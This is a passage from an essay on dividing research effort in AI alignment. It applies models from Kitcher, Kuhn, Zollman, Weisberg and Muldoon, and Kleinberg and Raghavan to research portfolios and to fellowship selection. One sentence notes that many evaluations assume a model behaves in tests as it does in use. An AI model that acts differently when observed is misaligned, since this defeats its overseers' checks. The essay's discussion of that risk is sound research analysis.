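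The benefit of spreading work across methods depends most on whether the methods would fail for the same reason. The table keeps the ceilings at 0.6 and 0.3 and changes only how they are related.

| Relation between the methods | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| B can work only if A can't | 0.583 | 0.748 | six and four (0.757) |
| Independent | 0.583 | 0.639 | seven and three (0.639) |
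| B can work only if A can | 0.583 | 0.567 | all on A (0.583) |

To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, as in the first row. That is the case that most favours spreading people across both methods. In the last row, B can help only when A is workable but the people on A fail, so putting people on B is poor insurance.

The name of an alignment approach is a poor guide to which row applies, since projects with different aims can rely on the same method. Many evaluations and training methods also assume that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. If that assumption is wrong, moving researchers between projects that share it protects the field less than moving them to work that doesn't, even if that work looks less promising.

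### Kuhn on the benefits of shared training

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for uniformity in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their careers on "normal science", extending a few admired solutions to new problems. They learn these solutions from textbooks and exercises and seldom question them. Before Newton, people who studied light belonged to rival schools, and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Once physicists agreed on the foundations, they could take up narrow, difficult questions that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the trouble.

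Kuhn thought that shared training also helps a field discover its mistakes, because people notice that something has gone wrong only if they know precisely what to expect. For example, researchers discovered the backup parts in GPT-2 only because they already had a detailed account of which parts picked the right name.

Kuhn's argument applies to alignment only in part. The fields he described adopted common training after some achievement had won over the rival schools. Alignment researchers have useful techniques but no comparable achievement, and they still disagree about what would count as one. Kuhn also thought it useful for scientists to weigh evidence differently, since some of them have to develop a new theory before the evidence clearly favours it. His account supports teaching standard techniques much more than it supports teaching a standard view of which problems matter.

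### How a group can settle too early

Kitcher assumes that researchers know each method's chances of success, but in practice researchers have to learn those chances, and they usually learn only about methods that somebody is using. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that a group in that situation may do better if its members share less information.

Zollman's main example was the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found none living in the stomach, and most researchers studied excess acid as the cause instead. The study had used a stain that shows the bacterium responsible poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that bacteria were the main cause and won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for it. Historians have since re-examined how much the 1954 study mattered, so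 the case illustrates the danger more than it proves it.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and tests Zollman's model. An old method is known to succeed at a rate of 0.5. A new one succeeds at a rate of 0.501, but researchers don't know whether it is better or worse. In each round, each researcher tries the method they favour 1,000 times, then revises their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees all the results, an unlucky run can persuade the whole group to drop the new method, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each researcher hears only from two neighbours in a ring, some are likely to keep trying the new method.

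Limited communication turned out to help only when the group was small, the data were sparse and the methods were hard to tell apart. For ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. When 100 researchers compared methods with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, the ring chose the better one in every run and the fully connected group did so in 99.12% of runs. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

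All three conditions plausibly hold in alignment. Most alignment researchers read the same public forums and company blogs, which helped sparse autoencoders catch on quickly. The same forums and blogs later spread the disappointing results, which helped people stop working on the method.

To keep a group from abandoning a method too early, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest demanding more evidence first, or having some stubborn people who keep testing it. Either makes more sense than keeping researchers ignorant of one another's work when information is already scarce. Zollman found that stubbornness could replace limited communication, but that a group with both might never agree. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that a group can do harm by taking too long to accept a good theory. *Better than Best* offers a milder remedy. In it, groups whose members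 adopt a better solution, but not necessarily the best one available, can outperform groups that always copy the best, because they try more possibilities before they settle.

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, looked at the same problem in terms of researchers' temperaments. They modelled a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares, where each square was one approach and its height represented how significant the results would be. "Followers" moved towards neighbouring squares where others had already found something, while "mavericks" avoided squares that anyone had visited. A population of 400 followers explored 17% of the significant squares. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, apparently because the mavericks helped followers who had got stuck.

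That last finding came from a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the code used "greater than or equal to" instead of the "greater than" in the published rule. Followers on flat ground had therefore been stepping back and forth between two squares. With the rule corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the significant squares on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks were present. Mavericks still added their own discoveries, but they no longer made the followers more productive.

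Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed another of the original model's results, that everyone should be a maverick, to implausible assumptions. In Thoma's alternative model, a mixture of explorers and followers can help. These models don't agree closely enough for a fellowship to use them to decide how many mavericks to admit. They also give every approach a fixed significance that researchers discover as soon as they try it, whereas an alignment researcher may never find out whether an abandoned approach was any good.

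### When every mentor uses the same score

Uniform selection can harm a field even if nobody cares which approach applicants favour. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining applicant. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people if neither used it.

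This can happen, for example, when two mentors each take one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary.

| Position of the outstanding applicant | Each mentor's own ranking | Shared score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
| Last | 20% | 20% |

If both mentors use the shared score, they take the top two people on one list. They get the outstanding applicant unless that person ranks last, so their chance of getting that applicant is 80%.

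If the mentors use their own rankings, the first to choose has a 50% chance of picking the outstanding applicant. If that mentor picks someone ordinary, the second has a 65% chance, made up of a 50% chance that the outstanding applicant is first on their list and a 15% chance (half of 30%) that the applicant is second, behind the person already picked. The chance that one of the two mentors picks the outstanding applicant is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%.

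The shared score is never worse than a mentor's own ranking, and it is more likely to put the outstanding applicant first. But two mentors are more likely to find that applicant between them if each uses their own ranking than if both use the score. Neither wants to be the one who gives up the score, because while the other uses it, a mentor's own chance of getting the outstanding applicant is 40% with the score and 38% without it.

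The loss in such models is usually small. In one case from Kleinberg and Raghavan, the shared ranking lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing a ranking does no harm and can even help. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that employers who each choose their source of advice selfishly still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. That guarantee requires rankings that are more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. It weakens if the rankings are systematically biased, for example if a score that discounts experience in distant fields often places better researchers below worse ones.

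MATS uses its central score to remove applicants, but mentors make the final choice, and one mentor may want an applicant whom another would reject. Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed that every employer would value the same applicant equally, so their model leaves out this further benefit of separate judgements. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* finds that, under certain conditions, a group of scientists can get better results when their standards differ moderately than when they are uniform.

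Mentors can't disagree about applicants whom a central review has already rejected. Suppose a central review recognises an unusual, excellent applicant 70% of the time, while each of three mentors would do so only 50% of the time. If the mentors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them recognises the applicant is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The same arithmetic applies to weak applicants. If each reviewer wrongly passes 10% of them, a central review lets through 10% and three separate mentors let through 27%. Separate reviews find more of the unusual, excellent applicants, but they take more reading and wrongly pass more weak ones, so they suit a programme that can check people carefully later.

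Applicants whom MATS rejects can try other fellowships, which limits the damage from any one score. They would have less protection if several programmes adopted the same rubric or used the same AI model to grade applications, because one mistake could then shut a person out of all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a small loss like this is hard to notice as it happens. MATS could look for it by sending each stream a few randomly chosen applicants whom the score had screened out, without telling mentors which ones they were, and seeing how often mentors wanted them.

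### Should alignment researchers spread their bets?

People who want a wider range of alignment research argue that nobody knows which approach will work, and this uncertainty strengthens their case a good deal. Suppose the ten researchers know that one method has a ceiling of 0.6 and the other 0.3, but not which is which. If they all pick the same method, their average chance of success is 0.437. If five work on each, it is 0.624 whichever method has the higher ceiling. They have even more reason to split up if a safe system needs both methods, because a group that has worked on only one can't succeed.

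Supporters of this view also doubt that experiments on current models will settle the question. A future system might fail in ways that today's models can't, so an approach with no results yet could still be the one that matters. Wentworth's complaint that researchers concentrate on easy problems is a version of this argument.

Those who favour concentration reply that the field already knows something about which approaches are productive. Researchers have worked on some theoretical approaches for two decades without producing a method that can be applied to a real model, and MIRI, which did much of that work, has given up technical research. Experiments on current models can at least show that an idea is wrong, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team found with sparse autoencoders. If very capable systems are only a few years away, researchers also have less time for approaches that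 would take decades to mature.

The two sides can agree that A is the better approach and still disagree about whether anyone should work on B. With ten researchers and a ceiling of 0.6 for A, putting one person on B is worthwhile if B's ceiling is above about 0.06. Someone who argues that no one should work on B must therefore believe that its ceiling is at most about a tenth of A's.

Failure can justify such a belief, but only if enough people have tried. Suppose three people work on B and fail. The chance that B can work falls from 0.3 to 0.13, which is still high enough to justify someone working on it. If ten people had failed, it would fall to 0.01. Failure by a few theorists is therefore weaker evidence against their approach than failure by a large group would be.

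The same reasoning applies to A, the popular method. If seven people work on it and also make no progress, its ceiling falls from 0.6 to 0.11, slightly below B's. People who do experiments would object that they have made progress, since they have found ways to detect or reduce several kinds of misbehaviour in current models. How much those results count depends on whether the methods will still work on more capable systems, and the two sides disagree about that.

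Kitcher also considered rival theories, only one of which is true. Here they might be that dangerous misalignment will resemble the failures of today's models, and that it will be something new. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities of the likelier and the less likely theory. If everyone works on the true one, the field gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If people divide and one theory overcomes its problems, the field gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. The chance that a true theory does so, given enough people, is *p*. Dividing is then better if:

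*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

With *u*₁ = 10, *u*₂ = 6 and *p* = 0.7, the left side is 4.2. If the field gives the likelier theory a 60% chance, the right side is 2 and the field should divide its effort. At 80%, the right side is 6 and the field should concentrate. The change comes at 71%, so two people who accept the same formula could recommend opposite policies because one is 65% confident in the likelier theory and the other is 75% confident.

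Kitcher's formula assumes that a theory that overcomes all its problems is correct. An alignment method might pass every available test and still fail on a later model. This makes *p* hard to estimate and is a reason to keep some people working on the alternative even after the first theory seems to have succeeded.

Automation may change the case for a narrower agenda sooner than any of these arguments do. If agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment can do much of the work on problems with clear tests, an extra person working on those problems adds little, as the tenth person did on method A. People would then be more useful on questions that nobody yet knows how to test, unless agents become equally good at those.
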